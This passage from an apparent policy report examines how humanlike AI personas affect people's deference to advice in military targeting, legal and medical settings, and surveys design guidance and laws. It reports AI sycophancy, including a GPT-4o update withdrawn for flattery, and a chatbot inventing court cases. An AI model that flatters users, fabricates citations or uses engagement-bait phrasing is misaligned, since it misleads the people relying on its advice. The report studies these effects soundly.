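Replacing the most influential robot with the least influential one would have prevented about 4 reversals in every 100 disagreements and left 65. The reversals lowered accuracy. Across the three versions, 65.0% of participants' first answers were right, but only 41.3% of their answers were right after the robot disagreed, which is worse than chance. The robot disagreed at random, so the answers it contradicted were usually right.

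Perceived competence may explain more of this than human likeness does. Participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves reversed their classifications more often. The three versions of the robot did not differ significantly in how intelligent they seemed. Participants were also less willing to change a classification from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so they deferred less when the robot's advice favoured killing.

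The experiment is weak evidence of how often real soldiers would defer. The participants were lay people, and they never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. The researchers also set the difficulty so that people would feel unsure, and did not model the task on real targeting. An analyst who can examine an image for several minutes has more reason to trust their own judgment than someone trying to remember a symbol. The comparison between versions is also incomplete, because even the mostly silent machine introduced itself aloud as a partner. Text alone, without a robot, might have had less influence.

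### People with military training

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university and came from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

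In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to the paper's statistical model.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. However, these percentages probably exaggerate underreliance. They are based on 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, about the number of easier rounds in which participants received any AI advice, so they seem to include people who were already right and had nothing to change.

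The cadets' training may explain why they resisted wrong advice more than the public did, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets still overrelied less on the AI after the researchers adjusted for this difference and for knowledge of AI. However, the public took the test three years before the cadets, and most of them were not American, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

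The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still being tested. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. A false claim about testing might therefore mislead trained users more than a human name would.

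A much larger military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a detailed replica of a real targeting system. The participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and explanations of the recommendations reduced that aversion. An officer who rejects a strike because the evidence is thin may be right, so aversion is not necessarily a mistake. Explanations that reduce it are an improvement only if they help officers recognize which strikes are justified.

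In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser in command simulations for three months, much longer than is usual in experiments. The cadets then had to decide how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After they had chosen, the adviser recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

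The robot's advice changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets it advised, and the human's changed the answers of 10 of 21. The adviser then recommended the reverse, protecting civilians at the cost of more deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Cadets often objected to the robot in terms they did not use about the human. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." As a group, they were still about as likely to change their answers after the robot's advice as after the human's.

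The experiment does not show that the robot's persona gave it this influence, because no cadet worked with a plain program. The groups were also small, so the true difference between robot and human could be as large as 26 percentage points in either direction. Since the dilemma had no correct answer, cadets who changed their minds were not necessarily overreliant.

The cadets' comments do fit the distinction between trust and deference. A study of 17 active-duty military aviators by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, similarly found that trust ratings were not enough to predict how much the aviators used automation.

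### Military systems in use

Military decision aids appear from public descriptions to be tools for handling data, with no sign of a persona. Kahn and colleagues describe several. The US military's Maven Smart System helps identify targets and gets information to commanders faster, and the United States has used it extensively in the war against Iran. Ukraine's Delta combines data from battlefield sensors. Israel's Lavender searches databases of suspected combatants, while its Gospel recommends targets. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Gospel reportedly also estimates how many civilians a strike would kill, though RUSI doubts that the system is as sophisticated and autonomous as some reports claim.

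None of these descriptions includes a human name, face or conversational manner, so a restriction on persona features would apparently leave the best-known targeting aids unchanged. Other systems may have personas, and a military could add a conversational assistant to any of these.

Restricting persona features would also not address the main worry about AI targeting systems, which is their speed. Kahn and colleagues say that with Maven, a US Army unit of 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. A team that small has less time to check each recommendation. This was part of the controversy over Lavender, whose operators, according to early reports, had only seconds to approve a target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect.

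Underreliance on automated advice can be as deadly as overreliance in war. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A rule that only made crews more suspicious of automated advice would not have prevented this error.

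### Legal advice for lay people

Someone with a legal problem often cannot tell whether advice is right, and may not find out until a court or council acts on it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) asked people in the UK how confident they would feel acting on advice from ChatGPT-4o or a lawyer. The advice covered 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law. Each participant saw ChatGPT's answer to nine problems and a lawyer's answer to the other nine, and rated each from 1 to 9.

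| Experiment | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, 50 people not told the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, 50 people told the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, 78 people not told the source | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were modestly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice in both experiments. The difference was not significant among people who knew the source, mainly because they were more willing to act on the lawyers' advice. Knowing that a lawyer wrote the advice may make people more willing to act on it, and a false title could exploit this. However, the evidence for this increase is weak, and the experiment that disclosed the source used true labels.

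In a third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell ChatGPT's answers from a lawyer's. If they had compared one answer from each source, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers in Schneiders and colleagues' study opened with a persona phrase such as "As a lawyer", although the study did not vary personas. The researchers removed these openings from the third experiment because they would have affected people's guesses, but left them in the first two. The openings can't fully explain ChatGPT's lead in the first experiment. If the other 15 answers had scored the same as the lawyers', those three would have needed to average almost 9.7 on a scale that ends at 9. ChatGPT's answers were also shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) and scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues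 suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

The study does not show overreliance, because the researchers did not check whether the advice was accurate. The difference could still matter in practice. In one problem, a council had told a homeowner to replace a planned metal fence with a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised complying and consulting a lawyer. The human lawyer explained that fences within the height limits usually need no planning permission, and that the rules restrict their colour or material only in places such as conservation areas. A homeowner who acted on ChatGPT's answer might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

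The participants were also only rating their confidence, with no fence, fine or landlord of their own at stake.

### A robot lawyer and two court presenters

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service, which generated legal documents and gave advice, as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint alleging that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. According to FTC letters about the case, the complaint also challenged a claim that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address.

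DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that a service performs like a human professional. The FTC said the company also had to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the legal features.

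Customers could tell from the word "robot" that they were dealing with a machine, so a rule that only required disclosure would not have addressed the complaint. The word "lawyer" implied a standard of competence that the company had not tested. The FTC responded by requiring evidence for such claims, whereas some bills on chatbots that pose as lawyers target the impersonation itself.

The Arizona Supreme Court's AI presenters have far more obvious persona features. In March 2025, the court introduced Daniel and Victoria, two AI-generated figures with human faces and voices who announce its rulings in short videos. The court made them with a program called Creatify, according to Fortune (2025). Arizona PBS's *Arizona Supreme Court unveils AI avatars to announce rulings* (2025) reports that they appear to be the first such characters in a US state court system.

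The presenters do not give advice. According to the Washington Examiner's *Arizona Supreme Court to use AI news reporters to explain rulings*, the justice who writes an opinion also drafts a news release, and all the justices must approve its wording. The justice and the court's communications staff then turn the release into a script. The AI does not interpret the ruling, so viewers who believe what Daniel says are relying on text that the court has checked, much as the surgeon's patients relied on vetted answers.

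The Arizona Supreme Court's AI presenters still carry risks. The court calls them "AI generated news reporters" (Fox 10 Phoenix, *AI reporters unveiled for Arizona Supreme Court*), but reporters are supposed to be independent of the institution they cover, and these two speak for the court. Mason Kortz told the Associated Press that some people watching with subtitles and no sound might take them for real reporters (Berkman Klein Center, *Arizona Supreme Court taps AI avatars*, 2025). The court has also experimented with different emotional deliveries, which could affect how viewers feel about a ruling even if the words stay the same.

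Critics objected when the presenters announced a decision in a death penalty case. Phoenix New Times reported that Chief Justice Ann Timmer called the criticism "fair" and said the court might introduce warnings or different avatars for sensitive decisions. The objection is about dignity, so it would apply even if every viewer understood the ruling.

A ban on human names and faces would stop the Arizona videos but not an advertisement for a "robot lawyer". A rule limited to decision support would allow the videos, and it would stop the advertisement if it covered claims of professional competence. But if the court let viewers ask Victoria what a ruling meant for their own eviction, Victoria would be giving advice and could then fall under the rule, and the justices could no longer approve every sentence in advance.

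### Judges and lawyers

Judges in many US courts receive a computer-generated estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The tools are usually simple; the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, adds up points for nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on how judges respond to such tools and found no sign of overreliance. Judges often overrode the recommendations, and in Virginia their influence on judges declined over time.

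The first randomized field trial with judges covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many errors in predicting who would reoffend as judges who did not see them. In some of the cases where judges followed the PSA, they presumably would have made the same decision without it.

The judges seem to struggle mainly with knowing when to override the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm by responding to useful information, such as a violent charge. Others did worse than the algorithm, partly because they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A persona that made all judges defer more would improve the second group's decisions but worsen the first's. It could also increase errors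 overall, because in one comparison the PSA alone made more errors than the judges.

The studies of judges' responses that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe did not vary persona features. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) lists humanlike design among the reasons people "unquestioningly obey" AI systems. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that judges and lawyers are particularly inclined to rely on AI because they may see it as efficient, impartial and fast. These are arguments rather than experimental findings, and judges' record of overriding risk scores is evidence against them.

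But a risk score is very different from a chatbot. Schneiders and colleagues describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer suing an airline relied on cases invented by a language model. Lawyers know how to look up a case, but this lawyer did not check. The invented cases looked like real citations, so they would have been just as convincing from a chatbot with no name or face. Requiring lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists would prevent this error more directly than changing the chatbot's manner.

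### From lay people to trained users

Trained users, like lay people, seem to defer to AI even when it has little persona. Holbrook and colleagues' participants followed a mostly silent machine, lawyers have relied on cases a chatbot invented, and clinicians have accepted wrong advice from image tools.

The amount of deference differed between the two tasks. Cadets in the aircraft task followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, while people in the drone experiment reversed about two-thirds of their classifications. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted, since some of the wrong advice in the aircraft task matched an answer the cadet had already given. If the cadets' accuracy in practice is a guide, they followed about 11% of the wrong recommendations that contradicted them. The same calculation gives about 35% for members of the public who did the aircraft task. They were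 lay people, like the drone participants, so training can't account for the whole difference. People probably defer more when the task gives them little evidence of their own.

Lawyers are also unlikely to prefer ChatGPT's legal advice in the same way lay people do, because a planning lawyer, for example, could spot a mistake about fences, although this protects clients only if the lawyer checks the advice.

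It is unclear whether the small effect of speech would apply in other settings. Kahn and colleagues varied only how they described the adviser, and Tossell and colleagues compared a robot with a person. Researchers could test this by repeating the drone experiment with trained analysts, realistic images and a text-only version. They should also vary what they tell the analysts about the system's testing, since the cadets responded more to that than to whether the adviser was human.

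## Design guidance and product choices

A company that wanted to build Dr. Anna could consult government guidance, engineering standards and the rules that AI developers publish for their own models. These documents mostly leave the choice of persona to the designer. Some call for companies to record humanlike features or to tell people that the adviser is an AI, and some call for warmth.

### Guidance for designers

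NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US standards institute. One of its 12 risks, "Human-AI Configuration", covers "inappropriately anthropomorphizing" a system, automation bias, overreliance and emotional entanglement. It also covers algorithm aversion, which can lead people to reject good advice. NIST warns that experts who are needlessly averse to AI may deprive themselves and others of its benefits.

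Its most direct instruction on persona features is to "track and document" them. The examples are human images, mentions of human feelings, and "cyborg imagery or motifs", which might include the robot icons that some experiments used for their plain advisers. Names, voices and professional titles are not among the examples. A company could comply by recording that Dr. Anna has a photograph and says she is sorry, without changing either feature.

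The section on this risk links to research, including Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion, but the instruction to track humanlike features cites no study. Still, given the uncertain evidence, recording these features makes more sense than banning them, because a hospital that knows which features a product has can test them.

Some of NIST's other suggestions could do more for Maria. It recommends evaluating claims about a system's capabilities with "empirically validated methods", which DoNotPay allegedly failed to do for its "robot lawyer". It also suggests that companies check that fine-tuning has not compromised safety and security controls. That check could miss the damage from training a model to be warmer, since the models Ibrahim and colleagues trained this way refused harmful requests about as often as before but made more factual errors.

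Google's People + AI Guidebook, a manual for product designers, accepts humanlike interfaces but advises designers to make clear that the product is an algorithm and what its limits are, because people who confuse an AI with a human may disclose more than they otherwise would or rely on it too much. Maria already knows that Dr. Anna is software, so she would gain more from learning its limits than from being told it is an algorithm.

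The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models in health warns that professionals and patients may overlook errors because of automation bias. That concern applies as much to a plain Symptom Checker as to Dr. Anna. IEEE 7014, an engineering standard from the same year, addresses warmth more directly. It sets out ethical practices for systems that detect or simulate emotion, so it treats simulated empathy as something to design responsibly rather than forbid.

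### How OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to behave

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The version published that October (OpenAI, 2025) had a guideline headed "Be warm", which asked for "frank, genuine friendliness" without therapy speak. By default, the model was supposed to sound like "a colleague, rather than a close personal friend".

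In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user says they feel a bit sad and asks how the model is doing. OpenAI's rules barred the model from saying it felt down too, because that would be pretending to have feelings. They also barred it from answering that it was a large language model without feelings, which OpenAI marked as "Not natural or empathetic", though someone like Shneiderman would probably prefer that answer. The approved reply said that the model was "chugging along as always" and offered to talk. The guideline on warmth cited no study of how warmth affects decisions.

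In the same version, OpenAI asked for "more explicit expressions of uncertainty" in high-stakes situations. The model was to use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" unless someone requested numbers. OpenAI ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. A model that met this standard perfectly would hedge only when it was wrong, much as SAM's voice rose only on errors. First-person speech would then help Maria decide whether to believe the advice.

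However, OpenAI made both warmth and the expression of uncertainty "guidelines", the lowest level of authority in the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can shift defaults at this level without asking explicitly, for example by writing casually, but must give an explicit instruction to change truthfulness or objectivity. In principle, a patient who writes casually about a swollen leg could therefore get fewer warnings and a lighter tone.

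OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. It drops most of the detailed style guidance, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on users' preferences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the Spec also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", which replaces a human job title with a product name.

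Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes care in the new Spec as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Care in this sense differs from a warm manner, so a plain Symptom Checker could show care by asking whether Maria has someone to look after her children while she goes for a scan.

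It is unclear how much the rewrite will change in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Another limit of the Spec that matters for advice is that it covers the model's behaviour, not the whole product. A false "Dr." is hard to reconcile with honesty about what the model knows, but if a company prints the title above the chat window, beside a photograph of a white coat, the model may have no part in the deception.

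Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists warmth, directness and calm among the traits Anthropic hopes Claude will have. It lets businesses give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. This is close to Google's position, and it has the same weakness for someone like Maria, who has no reason to ask. The constitution's reasoning is also based on values, not on experiments on advice.

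### What users can turn off

ChatGPT has fewer persona features than Dr. Anna, and its users can adjust some of them. The table draws partly on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which list changes up to August 2026.

| Feature | ChatGPT | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A product name | Ask it to answer to another name |
| Face | No human face | Nothing to turn off |
| Voice | Optional, with realistic pauses, emphasis and expressions of empathy | Type instead |
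| First-person speech | Yes | Ask it to avoid "I"; the release notes mention no switch |
| Professional title | None by default | Nothing to turn off |
| Warm manner | Conversational by default | Choose a base style and tone, and adjust warmth and emoji use |

The warmth setting gives users some of the control that Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' sliders gave. The setting changes how the model writes, but users can't tell whether turning it down also makes the model less likely to agree with their mistakes.

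In June 2025, OpenAI gave paying users a more humanlike version of the voice, with subtler intonation and a more realistic cadence, and said it was better at expressing empathy and sarcasm. OpenAI said the changes made conversations more fluid, but did not suggest that the voice's pauses reflected doubt. If the pauses don't reflect doubt, they are no more informative than the random rises and falls in SAM's voice.

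Products aimed at patients can have much more humanlike personas than ChatGPT. In 2025, Hippocratic AI was offering an agent called Ana, which phoned patients in a calm, friendly voice to prepare them for appointments. Patients who answer these calls have no settings menu where they can reduce the agent's warmth. Among tools for professionals, the legal assistant Harvey has a person's first name, while the best-known military targeting systems appear to have no persona.

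The company that trains a model often does not choose its persona. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, in November 2026 OpenAI began offering developers healthcare versions of its models, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. A developer could present the same version as a search box or as Dr. Anna. The citations might help a doctor check the advice, but they would help Maria less if, like the people in Yazan and colleagues' quiz, she seldom opens the chatbot's links.

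### Why companies favour warmth

Companies have good commercial reasons to make an adviser pleasant. In the experiment described earlier, users gave sycophantic replies higher ratings, and in the multi-country study, they sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot. A company that tracks ratings and message counts would see both results as benefits, even if nobody's decisions improved.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. These ratings measure whether an answer pleased the user, so an answer that missed a blood clot in the user's calf could still get a thumbs-up.

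OpenAI's release notes show frequent changes to ChatGPT's manner. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made replies "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it cut back on "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which seems meant to keep people reading. That change probably made the chatbot less manipulative, so a company can respond to users without making its chatbot more flattering.

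Another March update reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI said the update reflected user feedback and that the model was also more accurate. The effect on advice depends on which caveats disappeared. If the model had been attaching the same warning to everything, removing it would lose no information. But if warnings had appeared mainly when the model was likely to be wrong, removing them would make it harder for people to tell good advice from bad. User satisfaction could rise in either case.

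OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since a patient may benefit from spending an hour learning about a diagnosis, but it leaves the company to judge which hours are beneficial. An outside test of how often people follow wrong advice would be a better check on that promise than the time they spend on the site.

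Warmth can also have an honest commercial purpose. A frightened patient who finds a chatbot cold may close it and get no advice, which is bad for the company and possibly for the patient. None of the medical experiments described earlier shows how often this happens.

### One model for poems and blood clots

Xiao and colleagues want humanlike cues to match a system's purpose, so they suggest stronger behavioural cues for a companion than for a tool that completes computer code. This is sensible for products with one purpose, but a general assistant has many. In one afternoon, a user might ask the same chatbot to write a birthday poem, settle an argument about a film and explain why her leg is swollen.

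A company could build a separate medical product with a plainer manner, but many people would still put their medical questions to the assistant they already use. It could make the general assistant plain for everyone, but then someone who wants a funny poem would get a plainer assistant for the sake of a protection they don't need. The remaining option is for the assistant to change its manner with the topic.

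That requires a plain manner to switch to, and writing one is harder than it sounds. Cheng and colleagues had two people rate each of 700 language model replies, and at least one rater found humanlike behaviour in about 80% of them. Raters saw signs of feelings or opinions in 46%, of thinking in 40% and of a sense of self in 38%. The researchers had deliberately looked for a variety of humanlike replies, so the shares may be lower in ordinary use. Even so, deleting greetings and emojis would leave much of the humanlike behaviour. Only four of the papers the researchers reviewed gave concrete instructions for making a reply less humanlike.

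### A plain mode for consequential topics

A plain mode would switch on when the system detected a medical, legal or similarly serious question. OpenAI's release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 describe no such mode. Users can turn down the warmth themselves, but few would think to do so when worried about a blood clot.

OpenAI has several of the necessary parts. In 2025, it began automatically routing conversations with signs of acute distress to models that handled them better. What the user says triggers this switch, but it changes the model rather than the persona, and OpenAI wanted the language to remain "supportive and grounding". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes another automatic switch, which moves users to a version with stronger protections if the system estimates that they are under 18. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space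 for health questions, and said ChatGPT would suggest moving health conversations there. The purpose of the move was to give personal data extra protection rather than to make the advice plainer.

A topic detector would make mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 500 of every 10,000 conversations concern a serious decision, and that the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other conversations.

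| | Switches to plain mode | Keeps the usual manner |
|---|---|---|
| Serious conversations | 450 | 50 |
| Other conversations | 475 | 9,025 |

More than half of the conversations in plain mode would not need it. That may be acceptable, because an unnecessarily dry answer about a film does little harm. The company could make the detector more sensitive to catch some of the 50 it misses. But if plain mode interrupted people too often, they would look for a way to turn it off, and those who did turn it off would lose its protection.

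Timing is also a problem, because Maria might chat about her holiday for ten messages before mentioning her leg, and by then the persona will have had time to shape her impression of the system. A sudden change of tone could alarm her, or it could usefully show that the system is treating the question as serious. But the new tone would be the same whether the advice that followed was right or wrong, so it might make her more likely to act on wrong advice as well as right advice.

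Suppose Maria has deliberately chosen the warmest setting. OpenAI lets users override defaults on tone, and keeps its fixed rules mostly for serious dangers such as catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Her choice would therefore override a plain mode that was only a default. As a compromise, when the topic changes, the assistant could ask whether she wants plainer answers. This would respect her autonomy, but it would add a question when she may want help quickly.

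A plain mode that changed only the wording would not restore any accuracy the model lost when it was trained to be warm. A better design might work like the distress router. When Maria mentions her leg, the system could send the conversation to whichever model makes the fewest errors with upset patients who have already guessed their own diagnosis. That model could leave out the flattery but still give an explanation, state its doubts honestly and perhaps include one kind sentence.

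Companies are well placed to test whether this works. OpenAI already runs experiments to decide how long its models should think before answering. It could likewise test the plain mode against the usual manner, using the kind of trial with past medical cases proposed earlier. This would take little extra work for a company that changes its chatbot's tone several times a year.

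## What existing and proposed laws restrict

None of the laws described here requires a company to run such a trial or bans a human name, a face or a warm manner outright. They instead regulate whether users know they are dealing with an AI, which professional titles it uses, how it engages their emotions, whether it manipulates them, and whether they rely on it too much.

### Telling people that the adviser is an AI

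Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk directly to people to design the systems so that users are told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Dr. Anna's company could comply with one line on the opening screen and, under this article, keep the name, the photograph and the title.

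California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires more but applies to fewer advisers. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. They must include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. In a chat, the notice must stay on screen throughout. They can leave out both if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so the notice will usually mean that no clinician checked the advice. Maria may well assume that one did, and the law does not require the notice to state otherwise. The law does not apply if she uses a technology company's app instead of her clinic's.

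Disclosure seems to affect people's opinions of advice more than their decisions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people trusted advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but that belief had little effect on the advice's influence, either there or in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task. Where people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, disclosing that advice comes from an AI could even increase deference.

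These experiments varied who people thought was advising them. None tested the same humanlike chatbot with and without a notice, which is the comparison lawmakers need. A notice, like Dr. Anna's photograph, can't show whether the advice is right, so the better argument for it is that Maria is entitled to know what she is talking to.

### Professional titles

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the narrow ban on false titles discussed earlier. The state already barred unlicensed people from using certain words to suggest they were licensed. AB 489 extends that ban to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers both a system's advertising and its functions. It also forbids any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can enforce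 the law.

The name "Dr. Anna" would probably violate the law. The white coat in the photograph might not, because the law restricts terms, letters and phrases. The law also covers only health professions, so it would not have stopped DoNotPay from advertising a "robot lawyer".

Lawmakers in other states have targeted the service as well as the title. A 2025 Nevada law, AB 406, bars companies from representing that an AI can provide professional mental health care, and an Illinois law of the same year bars AI from conducting therapy. New York's S7263, as introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law as well as medicine, and owners could not avoid liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human.

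The New York approach would affect the plain Symptom Checker as much as Dr. Anna, so companies would find it harder to evade by deleting a title. But it could also discourage useful advice. A company worried about liability might have the system tell Maria only to consult a doctor, which is little help if she can't decide whether her leg is worth a visit.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

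China has the most extensive rules on humanlike AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft Interim Measures on 27 December 2025 and adopted the final version with four other authorities on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July.

China's draft rules covered AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication and engages in emotional interaction. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out that this could describe nearly every public chatbot. The final version is narrower and applies only when the emotional interaction is continuing. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, knowledge question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research among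 the services outside its scope.

Most decision support is therefore exempt, though calling a product a work assistant is not enough. These services are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Maria's single conversation about her leg would probably fall outside the Measures, however sympathetic Dr. Anna was. If Dr. Anna called every evening for a month to ask how Maria was coping, the Measures might well apply, and so would China's separate rules for health services.

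A company covered by these rules must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them again if they show signs of dependence, and prompt them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. A consultation about a swollen leg would end well before the two-hour prompt. The company must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover topics including training data, emergencies, complaints and how long people use the service. It does not have to cover how often users follow wrong advice, unless regulators add that topic.

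The fines are small. Latham & Watkins puts the usual maximum at about $15,000, or $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would matter far more to a large company.

Several companies withdrew products before the Measures took effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that custom agents on ByteDance's chatbot Doubao were due to go offline on 15 July. Humanlike and user-created agents on Alibaba's Qwen were due to go offline on 10 July, and Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Users protested at losing their chat histories.

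ByteDance attributed the change to "product function adjustments", so the link to the Measures is a strong inference from the timing. Users of Doubao and Qwen had been able to build assistants and tutors as well as companions, each with a fixed persona and way of speaking. Some of the assistants and tutors would presumably have been exempt. The companies may have found it easier to close the whole feature than to work out which characters offered continuing emotional interaction. A vague restriction on medical personas could likewise lead companies to remove advisers that help people.

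### Human appearance on screens and in robots

A separate Chinese draft directly addresses virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour, according to *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026). An animated Dr. Anna would seem to qualify, but it is unclear whether a still photograph beside a text chat would. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* reports that the draft would permit such figures but regulate them through security assessments and algorithm filings.

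The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and the rules were still a draft in August. That month, the Nankai University law professor 陈 (2026) warned in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that substandard virtual humans might give improper medical advice. The professor proposed licences and full audits for virtual humans used in diagnosis, and lighter supervision for those used in entertainment and basic customer service. Regulation would then depend on the stakes, much as Xiao and colleagues suggested for designers.

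On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry opened a consultation on a plan to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* by 周 and 张 (2026) of Xinhua, the state news agency. The article confirms the substance of news reports that described rules to protect people from unhealthy emotional bonds with the robots. The public had from 3 to 9 December to comment on the plan, so the standard's final wording is some way off.

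Under the plan, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot as long as it is switched on. It could not encourage emotional dependence, and it would need a one-touch control to turn off its emotional mode. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, adds that a tamper-proof identifier would let investigators trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible. This would be a practical answer to Shneiderman's worry that a persona hides the responsible company.

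The control is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a plain mode. It would apply in elderly care and medical settings, where a robot's suggestion might concern a fall or a missed pill. However, it would work only for people who thought to press it, and the robot would keep its humanlike body. The requirement would not affect chatbots on phones.

### Manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the system also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

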